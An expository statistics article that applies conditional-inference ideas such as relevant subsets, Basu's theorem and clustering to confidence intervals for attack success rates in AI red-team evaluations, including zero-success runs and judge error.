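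Here the bias is positive, so the intervals contain the true value more than 95% of the time. Paula could profit by betting that Peter's intervals contain the true value, but a reader who trusts the 95% figure would err toward caution. Brown doubted that the result could lead to a better procedure, and suspected that every reasonable test for this problem has such subsets.

Coverage for samples outside Brown's subset is below the nominal level, but the shortfall can be arbitrarily small, so these samples form a semirelevant subset. In *Properties of Students t* (1976), Robinson proved that the *t* interval has no negatively biased relevant subsets, which means that no strategy of betting against it makes an expected profit for every possible truth. Robinson set out a systematic series of such criteria in *Conditional Properties of Statistical Procedures* (1979). According to Casella, Robinson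 concluded that requiring a procedure to have no negatively biased semirelevant subsets was too strict, but that ruling out negatively biased relevant ones was about right.

Some well-known procedures don't meet even the weaker demand. In 1956 Fisher criticised another of Welch's methods, a test for whether two populations with different variances have the same mean. When the two samples happen to have equal variances, the test rejects a true hypothesis more often than its nominal error rate. Casella warns that this kind of criticism may be empty if the subset isn't a meaningful group of samples to compare with the data. It is unclear whether samples with equal variances form such a group, and Casella calls Fisher's argument for using them elusive. The choice of group is much clearer in Cox's example of the instruments.

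### When the confidence is protected

Neyman held that the 95% never applies to a finished interval. Pawitan and colleagues agree that it sometimes fails to apply, but argue that it does apply when nobody can exploit bets priced at 95%. They illustrate the difficulty with two observations, each equally likely to be $\theta-1$, $\theta$ or $\theta+1$, where $\theta$ is a whole number. The interval runs from the smaller observation to the larger. It misses $\theta$ in two of the nine equally likely outcomes, when both observations are $\theta-1$ or both are $\theta+1$, so its coverage is 7/9, or about 78%.

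If the observations are 3 and 5, $\theta$ must be 4, which the interval contains. If they are 3 and 4, $\theta$ must be one of the two, and the interval contains both. But if both observations are 3, the data fit $\theta$ values of 2, 3 and 4 equally well, and the interval contains only 3. Coverage is therefore 100% when the observations differ and one third when they are the same.

Someone who prices a bet on the interval at 7/9 after seeing two 3s is consistent as long as they price the opposite bet at 2/9. In Buehler's game, such a person loses money only over many rounds. Pawitan and colleagues add a betting market whose well-informed traders have already settled on a price of 1/3. The person can then lose immediately, because an outsider can sell them the bet for about 78 cents, buy the same bet in the market for about 33 cents, and keep about 44 cents whatever $\theta$ is. This guaranteed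 profit is called a *Dutch book*. The argument assumes that traders will adopt the conditional coverage as their price, which a follower of Neyman, who assigns no probability to a finished interval, need not accept.

Their theorem describes when the stated confidence is safe. It starts with a statistic $T$ whose observed value is $t$. As $\theta$ increases, $P_\theta(T\ge t)$ rises from zero to one, and its slope gives a density of confidence over the values of $\theta$. Dividing this density by the likelihood based on $T$ alone gives an "implied prior", $c_0(\theta)$. Multiplying that by the likelihood of the whole data set $y$ gives the full confidence density:

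$$c_f(\theta)\propto c_0(\theta)\,L(\theta;y).$$

If the area under $c_f$ over the reported interval equals the stated confidence for every possible data set, there are no relevant subsets.

The proof relies on four conditions. $T$ must be a single continuous number whose quantiles all increase strictly with $\theta$. The implied prior must be positive and have a finite integral over any bounded range, and its logarithm must be uniformly continuous in the data. The interval's endpoints must stay bounded when the data do.

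When $T$ is sufficient, ordinary 95% intervals based on it satisfy the theorem and also have the right coverage. When it isn't, an analyst can condition on an ancillary that supplies the missing information, and no further relevant subset will remain. Fisher advised this, and here it has a mathematical justification. It fits Welch's problem, where the missing information is the distance. If more than one ancillary can supply the information, the conditional coverage can depend on which one the analyst chooses.

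The theorem applies to continuous data. With counts, coverage and confidence agree only approximately, and only in large samples. The three-point example is also discrete, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

### A quantity that cannot be negative

Particle physicists have encountered this problem in published work. They often measure a quantity $\mu$ that can't be negative, such as the mass of a neutrino or the rate of a rare process, with an instrument whose errors can produce a negative reading $x$. In units of the instrument's standard deviation, the most powerful 95% upper limit on $\mu$ is $x+1.64$, which has exactly 95% coverage for every $\mu$. But a reading of −2 gives a limit of −0.36, and the interval is empty because $\mu$ can't be negative.

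If Paula bets only when $x$ is below −1.64, she wins every time. Cousins shows that she can also profit from much less extreme readings. The most favourable case for Peter is $\mu=0$. Half of all readings are then negative, and they include all of his errors, which make up 5% of all readings, so 10% of the limits from negative readings are wrong. For larger $\mu$ the proportion is higher. If she bets on all readings below 0.7, Peter's coverage on those readings is at most 93.4%. Fair odds would be about 14 to 1, but he is offering 19 to 1.

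No ancillary statistic is involved, because the data consist of a single, sufficient number. The theorem of Pawitan and colleagues doesn't apply to the limit, because $P_\mu(X\ge x)$ is above zero at $\mu=0$. Some of the confidence therefore falls on negative values of $\mu$, which are physically impossible. If an analyst removes that part and rescales the rest, the upper limit for a reading of −1 has a confidence of about 68%.

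One of several repairs physicists tried was to report zero whenever the limit came out negative. ATLAS, a large experiment at CERN, used this rule in searches published in 2011. The repaired procedure has 100% coverage when $\mu$ is exactly zero, so Paula can no longer be sure of winning and the formal definition of a relevant subset doesn't apply. Cousins argued that this evaded the problem, since conditional coverage is still too low for other values of $\mu$. The field's standard reference, the *Review of Particle Physics*, had by then dropped the simple limit in favour of three alternatives. One of them, which Cousins developed with Gary Feldman, has exact coverage and never gives an empty interval, but it sometimes gives a lower limit above zero as well as an upper limit.

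### An ancillary that should make no difference

Not every ancillary warrants conditioning. Dorigo (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Ordering*, studied two measurements of the same quantity that share an unknown scaling error. Their disagreement is ancillary, but unlike the distance in Welch's example, it is unrelated to the precision of their weighted mean. The exact likelihood therefore gives the same interval however much they disagree.

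Physicists often replace the exact likelihood with a covariance matrix, a table of the measurements' errors and how they are related. They sometimes calculate this table from the observed values, and then disagreement between the measurements affects the result. For measurements of 10 and 11 with individual errors of 0.5 and a shared error of 20%, the weighted mean is 10.5, but the approximate method gives 9.72, which is lower than either measurement. Another of Dorigo's examples uses logarithms of the measurements. He adjusted the exact and approximate methods to have the same 68.27% coverage, but in about 7.65% of simulated experiments, only one of the two intervals contained the true value.

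This confirms that intervals with equal coverage can support different conclusions from the same data, but it is weaker evidence of relevant subsets. Selecting only the pairs that disagree strongly, or only those that agree closely, doesn't make coverage too low for every true value. Dorigo found signs of a negatively biased relevant subset only by combining pairs that had extremely small disagreements with pairs that had very large ones, and he acknowledged that this was not a natural group to condition on.

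## Does a plain count of successes have Welch's problem?

In the simplest model of a red-team run, the evaluator fixes the number of attempts in advance, and each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability $p$. Welch's problem cannot arise under this model because two runs with the same count, such as 20 successes in 100 attempts, support the same conclusions about $p$. Neither run has another feature, like the distance in Welch's example, that could show its interval is more reliable.

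The interval can still mislead for other reasons. The worst case is when every attack in a run fails, which is the result a developer hopes for.

### Why nothing but the count matters

A particular sequence of outcomes with $s$ successes in $n$ attempts has probability $p^s(1-p)^{n-s}$, whatever order the successes come in. Among runs with 20 successes, every order is therefore equally likely whatever the target rate is, so the count is sufficient, meaning that also knowing the order doesn't help to estimate the rate.

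Sufficiency alone doesn't rule out Welch's problem, because the mean and the distance in his example are together sufficient too. The count is also *complete*, which means that the only function of it that averages zero for every possible value of the unknown quantity is the one that always equals zero. Welch's pair isn't complete, because the distance $R$ averages one third whatever $\theta$ is. So $R-\tfrac13$ averages zero for every $\theta$, although it is almost never zero in a particular sample.

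Nothing similar is possible with the count. Suppose that some function $h$ of the count did average zero for every target:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} h(k)\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}=0\quad\text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

If we divide the sum by $(1-p)^n$ and write $r$ for $p/(1-p)$, we get a polynomial in $r$ that equals zero for every positive $r$. A polynomial of degree $n$ has at most $n$ roots unless all its coefficients are zero, so $h(k)$ must be zero for every count $k$.

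In 1955 Debabrata Basu proved that a complete sufficient statistic is independent of every ancillary statistic. Lauritzen gives a short proof, applied here to a run. Take any yes-or-no feature of a run that has the same probability $a$ whatever the target is. Let $a(k)$ be its probability among runs with $k$ successes, which doesn't depend on the target either, because the count is sufficient. These probabilities average $a$ over all runs, so $a(k)-a$ averages zero for every target. By completeness, $a(k)=a$ for every count, so the feature is as common among runs with no successes as among runs with 20 or 90.

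Suppose an evaluator tosses a coin before each of 100 attempts to decide which of two identical copies of the system receives it. The first copy might get 60 attempts in one run and 45 in another. This split is ancillary, so it is independent of the number of successes. Wald and Wilson intervals depend only on that number, so their coverage is the same among runs with a 60–40 split as among all runs.

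The scored outcomes alone contain no ancillary feature to condition on. When the true success rate is extremely low, almost every run consists entirely of failures, so any yes-or-no feature of the outcomes is either almost certain or almost impossible, depending on whether an all-failure run has it. If the feature's probability is the same for every true success rate, as an ancillary feature's must be, it can only be one or zero, and the feature can't distinguish one run from another.

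Basu's theorem also explains why Welch's example needed an unusual distribution. Lauritzen applies the theorem to measurements with normally distributed errors of known variance, and concludes that their mean is independent of their spread. Two such measurements that nearly coincide therefore give neither a better nor a worse estimate than two that are far apart. By the same theorem, Welch's remedy has no extra information to use if every attempt has the same chance of success. Ancillaries can still be useful in other cases. *The Family of Ancillary Statistics* (Basu, 2011, a reprint of an earlier paper) points out that a set of them can sometimes contain all the information in a sample.

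### A run in which every attack fails

Paula, the gambler in Buehler's game, could also base her bets on the number of successes. Basu's theorem doesn't cover this number, which isn't ancillary because its distribution depends on the target rate. With Wald intervals, it gives her an easy profit. The interval after 100 failures or 100 successes has zero width and contains no rate strictly between 0% and 100%, so for every target rate in that range, Paula wins whenever she bets against such an interval. These runs therefore form a relevant subset in the strict sense, with coverage of zero instead of 95%.

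Welch's fixed-width interval had exactly 95% coverage over all samples, but the Wald interval's coverage is often well below 95%. If the target is 1%, all 100 attempts fail in $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of runs. The interval contains 1% only with one to five successes, so its coverage is about 63%. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) notes that, for any fixed number of attempts, Wald coverage falls to zero as the target approaches 0% or 100%.

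The bootstrap has the same weakness. Resampling a list of 100 failures always produces 100 failures, so the interval again has no width. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found zero-width intervals from both methods when they calculated error bars for language models on a 15-question mathematics competition.

A better formula solves the problem without conditioning on anything. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities. It excludes a candidate rate if that rate would give so few successes, or so many, less than 2.5% of the time. After 0 successes in 100 attempts, its lower limit is zero and its upper limit is the solution of

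$$(1-p)^{100}=0.025,\qquad p=1-0.025^{1/100}\approx3.6\%.$$

This is close to the Wilson limit of 3.7%. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, suggest a simpler method for elementary courses: add two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures to the results, then use the Wald formula. For a run of 100 failures, this gives an upper limit of 4.6%.

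Doctors often use a lower figure, 3.0%, from the *rule of three*. If an event has not happened in $n$ trials, the rule puts the upper 95% limit on its probability at $3/n$. This approximates the solution of $(1-p)^n=0.05$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3. For 100 attempts, the exact solution is 2.95%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule for more than 30 patients and asked surgeons to remember it when reading reports of operations with no complications.

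The rule gives a smaller upper limit than Clopper–Pearson because it is one-sided. It allows a 5% chance that the true rate lies above the interval, while the two-sided method allows 2.5% at each end. Either is reasonable, but an evaluator should choose one before the run. Suppose someone normally reports Clopper–Pearson intervals but switches to the one-sided limit whenever every attack fails. If the target's true success rate is just above 2.95%, the interval misses it when no attack succeeds, which happens 5% of the time, and when eight or more succeed, which happens another 1% of the time. Coverage drops to 94%, although each method has at least 95% coverage when used consistently.

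### What the upper limit says about rare failures

A clean run of 100 attempts is strong evidence against a target rate of 10%, at which only about 3 runs in 100,000 would be clean. It is fairly strong evidence against any rate above 3.6%, but hardly any evidence against a rate of 1%, at which more than a third of runs would be clean.

Treating a clean run of 100 attempts as a pass is risky, because the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the target rate is still 3.6%. At that rate, another 100 attempts would produce at least one success 97.5% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, the data are therefore consistent with nearly every repetition of the evaluation breaking the system, and also with none doing so.

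The upper limit is also not an estimate. The results fit a target of 0.1%, which would give a clean run 90% of the time, far better than they fit 3.6%. Eypasch and colleagues quote the statistician James Hanley as saying that the rule of three lets us be "95% confident" that the probability is no higher than the limit. A reader could easily take this as a 95% probability, the interpretation that Neyman rejected. In *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three*, Aronson applies the rule without giving the confidence level, and says that an event not seen in 100 people has "up to a 3% chance" of occurring in practice. But the probability could be higher, since even at a rate of 4%, about one run in 60 would be clean.

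An evaluator needs 3,000 attempts without a success to get the rule-of-three limit down to 0.1%. Even then, if the true rate were 0.1%, attacks would succeed about 1,000 times in a million similar attempts. The limit also applies only to attempts like those in the run, so a hundred failed attempts with one kind of attack don't limit the success rate of a different kind.

Upper limits are awkward to combine or compare. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining probabilities from the rule of three makes the result even more pessimistic. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts in each of ten categories of harm, and every attempt fails. The limit for each category is 3%, so the average of the ten limits is also 3%. Pooling all 1,000 attempts gives a limit of only 0.3% on the average rate across the categories.

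According to the same work, decision makers may mix methods when they compare risks. If one system fails in none of 50 attempts and another fails in two of 50, the rule of three gives the first an upper limit of 6%, while the second has an observed rate of 4%. Comparing these figures would make the first system look worse, even though it failed less often.

### Why coverage depends on the target

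Even a better formula can't give exactly 95% coverage at every target rate, because the number of successes is always a whole number. As the target rate changes, it moves out of the interval for one possible count after another, and each time coverage drops suddenly by the probability of that count.

Brown and colleagues give an example for Wald intervals and 100 attempts. Coverage is 95.2% if the true success rate is 10.6% but 91.1% if it is 10.7%. Coverage drops because the interval for six successes ends at 10.65%, so it includes 10.6% but not 10.7%, and six successes occur in about 4% of runs at these rates.

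A larger run can also have lower coverage. For a target of 0.5%, Wald coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 attempts, then falls to 79.2% at 592. With the extra attempt, the interval for a single success no longer reaches 0.5%, and about 15% of runs have exactly one success. Coverage has recovered to 94.8% by 953 attempts, but one more attempt reduces it to 85.2%. The usual textbook precautions don't help much. One common rule allows the Wald formula when the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least five, but Brown and colleagues prove that coverage can still be as low as 87.5% under this rule, even in very large runs.

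Every interval for a proportion has jumps of this kind unless the procedure adds a random element of its own. The jumps are smaller for better formulas, as exact binomial calculations for 100 attempts show:

| Target rate | Wald coverage | Wilson coverage | Clopper–Pearson coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 90.5% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 63.3% | 92.1% | 98.2% |
| 5% | 87.7% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| 20% | 93.3% | 94.1% | 96.7% |

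Clopper–Pearson coverage never falls below 95%. For targets with a true success rate below 3.6%, it is at least 97.5%, because even a run with no successes gives an interval that extends above the true rate, so the interval can miss only by starting too high. Brown and colleagues call the method "wastefully conservative" except for people who insist on at least 95% coverage at every target. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) reports that practitioners use exact intervals widely even though methodologists often consider them too wide. A safety evaluator has more reason than most to accept the extra width, since missing a low but real failure rate may have serious consequences.

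The Wilson interval can miss the target too often when the success rate is very low. For 100 attempts, the interval for one success starts at 0.18%, so a target just below that is inside the interval only if every attempt fails. This happens in 83.8% of runs, the lowest coverage that Agresti and Coull found for this number of attempts. More attempts don't remove the problem, but they move it closer to zero, to near 0.018% with 1,000 attempts. When the interval misses the target there, it lies entirely above it, so the error is at least in the cautious direction.

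These jumps depend on the target's true success rate, which nobody knows, whereas in Welch's example anyone could work out from the distance between the measurements whether coverage was high or low. A reader who sees 7 successes in 100 attempts can't tell whether coverage at the target's true rate is 94% or 97%, and so has no reason to trust this interval less than other Wilson intervals.

### Coverage averaged over many rates

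Statisticians often summarise such results by averaging coverage over all possible targets. Agresti and Coull defend this practice, arguing that most users probably think of 95% as average performance over many different problems, not the worst possible performance. They calculated average coverage of 92.2% for Wald, 95.1% for Wilson and 96.5% for Clopper–Pearson, for runs of 100 and rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

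Bowyer and colleagues obtained a similar figure in a simulation that imitated tests of language models with independent questions. They drew 100 true success rates evenly from 0% to 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four test sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They repeated this with five random seeds and counted how often various intervals contained the true rate. At 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the normal approximation, which are Wald intervals in this setting, contained it 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely, and both methods did worse in smaller tests. Wilson intervals came close to their nominal level at every size.

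The shortfall of 2.5 points may not be a good guide to well-defended systems, because few of the simulated systems resembled one. When rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, only one in a hundred is below 1%. Bowyer and colleagues also ran tests with less evenly spread rates, including some centred on 17%, and with fixed rates of 50%, 80% and 95%. A 95% rate is equivalent to a 5% rate with successes and failures swapped, so none of the fixed-rate tests covers rates near zero.

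The result is very different for someone who mostly evaluates systems that rarely fail. If the true rates were spread evenly between 0% and 1%, and each run had 100 attempts, Wald intervals would contain the true rate only about 37% of the time, while Wilson intervals would contain it about 94% of the time. Neyman's long-run argument applies to the problems an evaluator encounters, so an average over all possible success rates is a poor guide to how often a red team's intervals will contain the true rate.

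## What in a real red-team run can play the part of Welch's range?

A bare count of successes leaves nothing to condition on, but the log of a real run usually also records which prompt the tester used in each attempt, how often the tester tried that prompt, its category of harm, and whether the judge returned a verdict. Some of these features could serve the same purpose as the *range* in Welch's example, which is the distance between the two measurements. To qualify, a feature has to be ancillary and show how far the observed rate is likely to be from the target rate.

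Survey statisticians have the same problem when a random sample contains too many people of one kind or some people don't answer. *Conditional inference in survey sampling* (Rao, 1985) argues for judging an estimate by how it would perform across samples with the same make-up as the one obtained. In a red-team run, the closest equivalents to that make-up are the number of scored attempts, the mix of prompts, and how attempts cluster on the same prompts.

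### The number of scored attempts

The number of attempts is ancillary if the budget alone decides whether a run has 25 or 400, but the number of *scored* attempts may not be ancillary, because calls fail, providers block replies, and some judges refuse to read harmful text.

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a Brazilian Portuguese language model, used Claude as its judge, and Claude refused to score two of the six safety items regardless of what the tested model answered. This left only four scored items for every model, and the original results didn't mention this. Because the refusals didn't depend on the answers, the number of scored items doesn't indicate how safe a model is. But the score now covers only prompts that Claude is willing to judge, which may be easier or harder than the rest.

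Often, though, an attempt's outcome affects whether it gets a score. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for penetration testing (authorised attacks on computer systems), argues that blocked, truncated and half-compliant replies come disproportionately from attacks that were working. If a judge can't score 30% of successes and 5% of failures, then at a true success rate of 20%, an average run of 100 attempts yields 90 scores, including 14 successes, and an observed rate of about 15.6%. At a true rate of 50%, it yields 82.5 scores. The number of scored attempts therefore depends on the true rate, so it isn't ancillary. Wald and Wilson intervals would both be centred near the observed rate instead of the true one.

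Many testing tools go further and record an unscored attempt as a failure, which would lower the observed rate in this example to 14%. *Agentic Security* confirmed this practice in its evaluation of PyRIT, a red-teaming toolkit.

Which items get answered also depends on the judge. In tests for *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how sensitive AI judges are to wording, one judge declined a quarter of the items in one task, while another declined none of them. Rewording the instructions could also change whether a judge answered. Evaluators who analyse only the answered items may therefore be comparing different sets of prompts without knowing it. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* recommends reporting how often the judge refused each item, which would at least make the problem visible.

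### The mix of prompts

The mix of prompts comes much closer to Welch's range. Suppose half of a large population of harmful prompts are easy for an attacker, with a 50% success rate, and half are hard, with a 2% success rate. The target rate for the whole population is then 26%. An evaluator draws 100 prompts at random and tries each once.

The number of easy prompts in the run, $K$, varies like the number of heads in 100 coin tosses, whatever the two success rates are. It is therefore ancillary, but only because the evaluator knows that the population is half easy and half hard. *On Estimating Domain Totals Over a Subpopulation* (He, 1995) states this condition for surveys: the number of sampled people in each group is ancillary when the groups' population sizes are known. If the evaluator didn't know the shares, $K$ would be evidence about them, and so about the target. $K$ would also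 stop being ancillary if testers moved towards categories in which their attacks were succeeding.

Tillé (1998), in *Estimation in Surveys Using Conditional Inclusion Probabilities*, uses heights to show the effect of an uneven mix. A population has equal numbers of men and women, but a random sample of 200 contains 90 men, with an average height of 172, and 110 women, with an average of 164. The sample mean is 167.6, while weighting men and women equally would give 168. The sample mean is unbiased over all possible samples, but it is too low on average among samples with too many women.

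In the red-team example, the two groups differ far more. The Wald interval contains 26% when the run has 19 to 35 successes, which happens in 94.3% of all runs. The Wilson interval contains it when the run has 18 to 34 successes, which happens in 94.8% of runs. Both percentages change greatly once we know how many easy prompts the run included. The conditional figures below are exact binomial calculations.

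| Easy prompts out of 100 | Average observed rate | Wald coverage | Wilson coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 18.8% | 53.5% | 65.7% |
| 40 | 21.2% | 79.0% | 86.6% |
| 50 | 26.0% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| 60 | 30.8% | 88.1% | 82.4% |
| 65 | 33.2% | 71.2% | 62.4% |

The Wilson formula, which solved most of the problems with very low rates, doesn't solve this one. The reason is visible in the variance of the number of successes, which splits into two parts:

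$$\underbrace{100(0.26)(0.74)}_{19.24}=\underbrace{50(0.5)(0.5)+50(0.02)(0.98)}_{13.48}+\underbrace{100(0.25)(0.5-0.02)^2}_{5.76}.$$

The 13.48 comes from luck within each category, and the 5.76 from luck in the mix. Both interval formulas allow for the total. But a reader who knows the mix doesn't have to treat it as luck. With 50 easy prompts, the mix is exactly right, so the interval is wider than it needs to be. With 60, the mix raises the observed rate by 4.8 points on average, and the interval doesn't adjust for that.

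Very uneven runs are uncommon. About 2.8% of 100-prompt runs have at least 60 easy prompts, and about one in 570 has at least 65. In Welch's example, by contrast, two samples in five belonged to the group with poor coverage. But a larger run doesn't make the problem rarer. An excess of 100 easy prompts in a run of 10,000 is about as common as an excess of ten in a run of 100. It also distorts the result about as much relative to the interval's width, because the interval is narrower too.

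Large differences between categories are realistic. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a jailbreak study with ten prompts in each of 16 categories. Without any jailbreak, the prompts succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time overall, depending on the model, but between 80% and 94% of the time in some categories. They argue that complying with many of those prompts was harmless, so the high rates don't prove that the models were unsafe. Using a fixed number of prompts per category, as the jailbreak study did, also removes the mix as a source of luck. If the evaluator in the two-category example always took 50 prompts from each half, the mix would never vary and the Wald interval's coverage would always be 97.6%.

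### A run with 31 successes

In one possible run with 60 easy prompts and 40 hard ones, 30 of the easy prompts and one of the hard prompts succeed. The observed rate is 31%, and the Wald interval runs from 21.9% to 40.1%. The interval contains the target of 26%, but a reader of the report wouldn't know that.

The reader could tell that the interval is probably too high, because half of the easy prompts succeeded, against 2.5% of the hard ones, and the run had more than its share of easy prompts. Among runs with this mix, about 12% of Wald intervals miss the target, and nearly all of those lie entirely above it. The reader can see all this without knowing the true rate. Post-stratification, which reweights the categories to their known shares, would use this information.

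Runs with 60 easy prompts only partly resemble Welch's example, because they don't form a relevant subset, which is a set of runs where coverage falls short whatever the true success rates are. If both categories had a success rate of 10.6%, the mix of prompts wouldn't affect the number of successes, and Wald coverage would be 95.2% for any mix. Paula therefore couldn't be sure of a profit in Buehler's game by betting against every interval from a run with 60 easy prompts.

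The looser term *recognizable subset* fits better. According to Cousins, Fisher introduced it in 1956 for a group whose members are known to have a different probability from the population as a whole. Dorigo also distinguishes recognizable subsets, which anyone can identify after the experiment, from relevant ones, and treats recognizability as the weaker notion. Runs with 60 easy prompts form a recognizable subset for anyone who knows that the categories have very different success rates.

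In this run the evidence for such a difference is overwhelming. If the categories had the same success rate, the 31 successes would fall at random among the 100 prompts, and fewer than one run in ten million would have so few of them among the 40 hard prompts. The strict definition includes even possibilities that this run makes extremely implausible. That is sensible if Paula wants a guaranteed profit, but it seems too strict a requirement for telling a reader that the interval is probably too high.

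An argument similar to Welch's can be made against conditioning here too. An estimator is *minimax* if it has the smallest possible worst-case error. An estimator that is minimax for every fixed number of sampled people in a group need not be minimax when that number is random. An evaluator who cares only about performance over all runs may therefore have a reason not to treat each mix separately.

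### Repeated tries at the same prompt

Testers often try each prompt several times, since a language model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. If some prompts are easier than others, the results from repeated tries of the same prompt are correlated, and those tries form a *cluster*. The usual measure of this correlation is the intraclass correlation, $\rho$, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes as the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks rather than inconsistency on the same task.

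Suppose that a run has $m$ tries at each prompt and that a single try has variance $\sigma^2$. The number of successes at one prompt then has variance

$$m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2=m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of attempts by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent attempts that would estimate the rate equally well. With ten tries at each of ten prompts and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 100 attempts estimate the rate about as well as 18 independent ones would.

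If 20 of the 100 attempts succeed, the correction raises the standard error from 4 to 9.4 percentage points and widens the Wald interval to 1.6%–38.4%. The uncorrected interval contains the target in about 60% of such runs, according to the normal approximation, which is rough with only ten prompts.

Clusters also make a run without successes less reassuring. At a target rate of 5%, 100 independent attempts would all fail in 0.6% of runs. If the 100 attempts were ten tries at each of ten prompts, and all tries at a prompt always had the same result, they would all fail in 60% of runs.

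Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns evaluators not to put the effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, because that size is only an approximation and the formula needs a whole number of independent attempts. Kaur recommends a model that represents the correlation directly, such as the beta-binomial, which gives each prompt its own success probability.

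Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, used Anthropic's models to measure how much clustering affects standard errors in three ordinary benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM includes the same math problems in several languages. The method takes the usual variance and adds the products of the deviations for every pair of questions in the same cluster, so it doesn't assume that all clusters have the same correlation. The last column below gives the approximate coverage that each ratio implies for an ordinary 95% interval.

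| Benchmark | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Implied coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 48% |
| MGSM | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 70% |
| RACE-H | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 92% |

MGSM has ten versions of each of its 250 problems, so its ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. None of the three benchmarks is a red-team test, so their ratios can't be assumed to apply to one. But they show that the correction can be negligible or very large, so an evaluator has to calculate it from the data.

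Red-team papers sometimes ignore the correlation between repeated attempts on the same prompt. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) treats five seeds for each of 1,000 prompts as 5,000 separate trials. Its Wilson intervals are right for the wider population of prompts only if every prompt is equally easy to break. If the correlation between seeds were 0.5, the 5,000 trials would carry about as much information as 1,670 independent ones, and a nominal 95% interval would have about 74% coverage. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers to the same question in this way.

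*Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of AI agents in healthcare, makes a similar choice but is more open about it. It replays the same 20 attack scenarios on five models and pools the results as 100 trials to compute a Wilson interval, but it acknowledges that the trials are not fully independent. It also includes a test that counts each scenario once.

Readers sometimes can't make the correction themselves. Kaur examined the model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 held-out prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Taking each prompt as one trial, the exact 95% interval is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which matters most to users. Kaur also reviewed nine public safety disclosures from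 AI developers and found that none reported how strongly outcomes were correlated.

Ignoring clusters causes a different problem from the one in Welch's example, where the 95% figure is correct over all runs. Ignoring them makes the interval too narrow on average, so over all runs, fewer than 95% of the intervals contain the true success rate.

Even after an evaluator allows for the correlation between attempts on the same prompt, how the attempts are divided among prompts can play the part of Welch's range. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the evaluator makes one attempt on each of 100 prompts or ten attempts on each of ten, and that the true success rate is 20% and the correlation is 0.5. A margin of 15.4 points would give 95% coverage on average, but about 90% for runs with ten prompts and nearly 100% for runs with 100. The number of prompts plays the same part as the choice of instrument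 in Cox's example.

This works only if the layout doesn't depend on the results. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that testers may stop trying a prompt as soon as one attempt succeeds. Easy prompts then have small clusters and hard prompts have large ones, so the cluster sizes are evidence about the success rate.

### When the judge is wrong

A judge's mistakes do something else again: they change the number that the interval estimates. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula. If the true rate is $\alpha$, and the judge flags a share $t$ of real successes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of failures, the observed rate will on average be

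$$t\alpha+f(1-\alpha).$$

If a judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures, and the true success rate is 2%, the judge will flag $0.9\times2\%+0.05\times98\%=6.7\%$ of attempts. Nearly three quarters of the reported successes will be false alarms, because failures outnumber successes 49 to 1.

More attempts make the interval less likely to contain the true rate of 2%. With 100 attempts, the Wilson interval contains it in about 19% of runs, mostly because the interval is still wide. With 1,000 attempts, it almost never does. With 10,000, a typical interval would run from about 6.2% to 7.2%, which is a precise estimate of how often the judge flags something.

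The same judge's two kinds of mistake cancel when the true success rate is one third, so it would overstate lower rates and understate higher ones. In the two-category example, it would change the easy prompts' rate from 50% to 47.5% and the hard prompts' rate from 2% to 6.7%, but the overall rate would only move from 26% to 27.1%. An evaluator who checked only the overall rate against human verdicts could easily conclude that the judge was accurate.

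If the error rates are known, an evaluator can work backwards:

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{observed rate}-f}{t-f}.$$

An observed 6.7% then gives the correct 2%. But when successes are rare, small errors in $f$ change the estimate a lot. An evaluator who believed the judge wrongly flagged 4% of failures would get 3.1%, and one who believed 6% would get 0.8%. Distinguishing a false-alarm rate of 4% from one of 6% takes well over a thousand human-checked failures, so the uncertainty about the judge can easily exceed the uncertainty from the run.

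This correction requires more than the judge's overall accuracy. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with the same true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The judge misses more successes on one system, giving an expected observed rate of 46%, and raises more false alarms on the other, giving 60%. With enough attempts, the two intervals would not overlap, which would wrongly suggest that one system is safer.

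Some researchers do check their judges. For *SARSteer* (2025), which tests a way of making audio language models refuse harmful requests, people labelled 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had wrongly flagged 43 safe responses and missed three unsafe ones. The paper concludes that its reported success rates are upper bounds on the true rates. That is likely for most of them, but the 500 responses came from five models, with and without the defence, so the judge's misses could still outnumber its false alarms for a particular model or attack.

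## Do conditional remedies carry over to red-team and benchmark reports?

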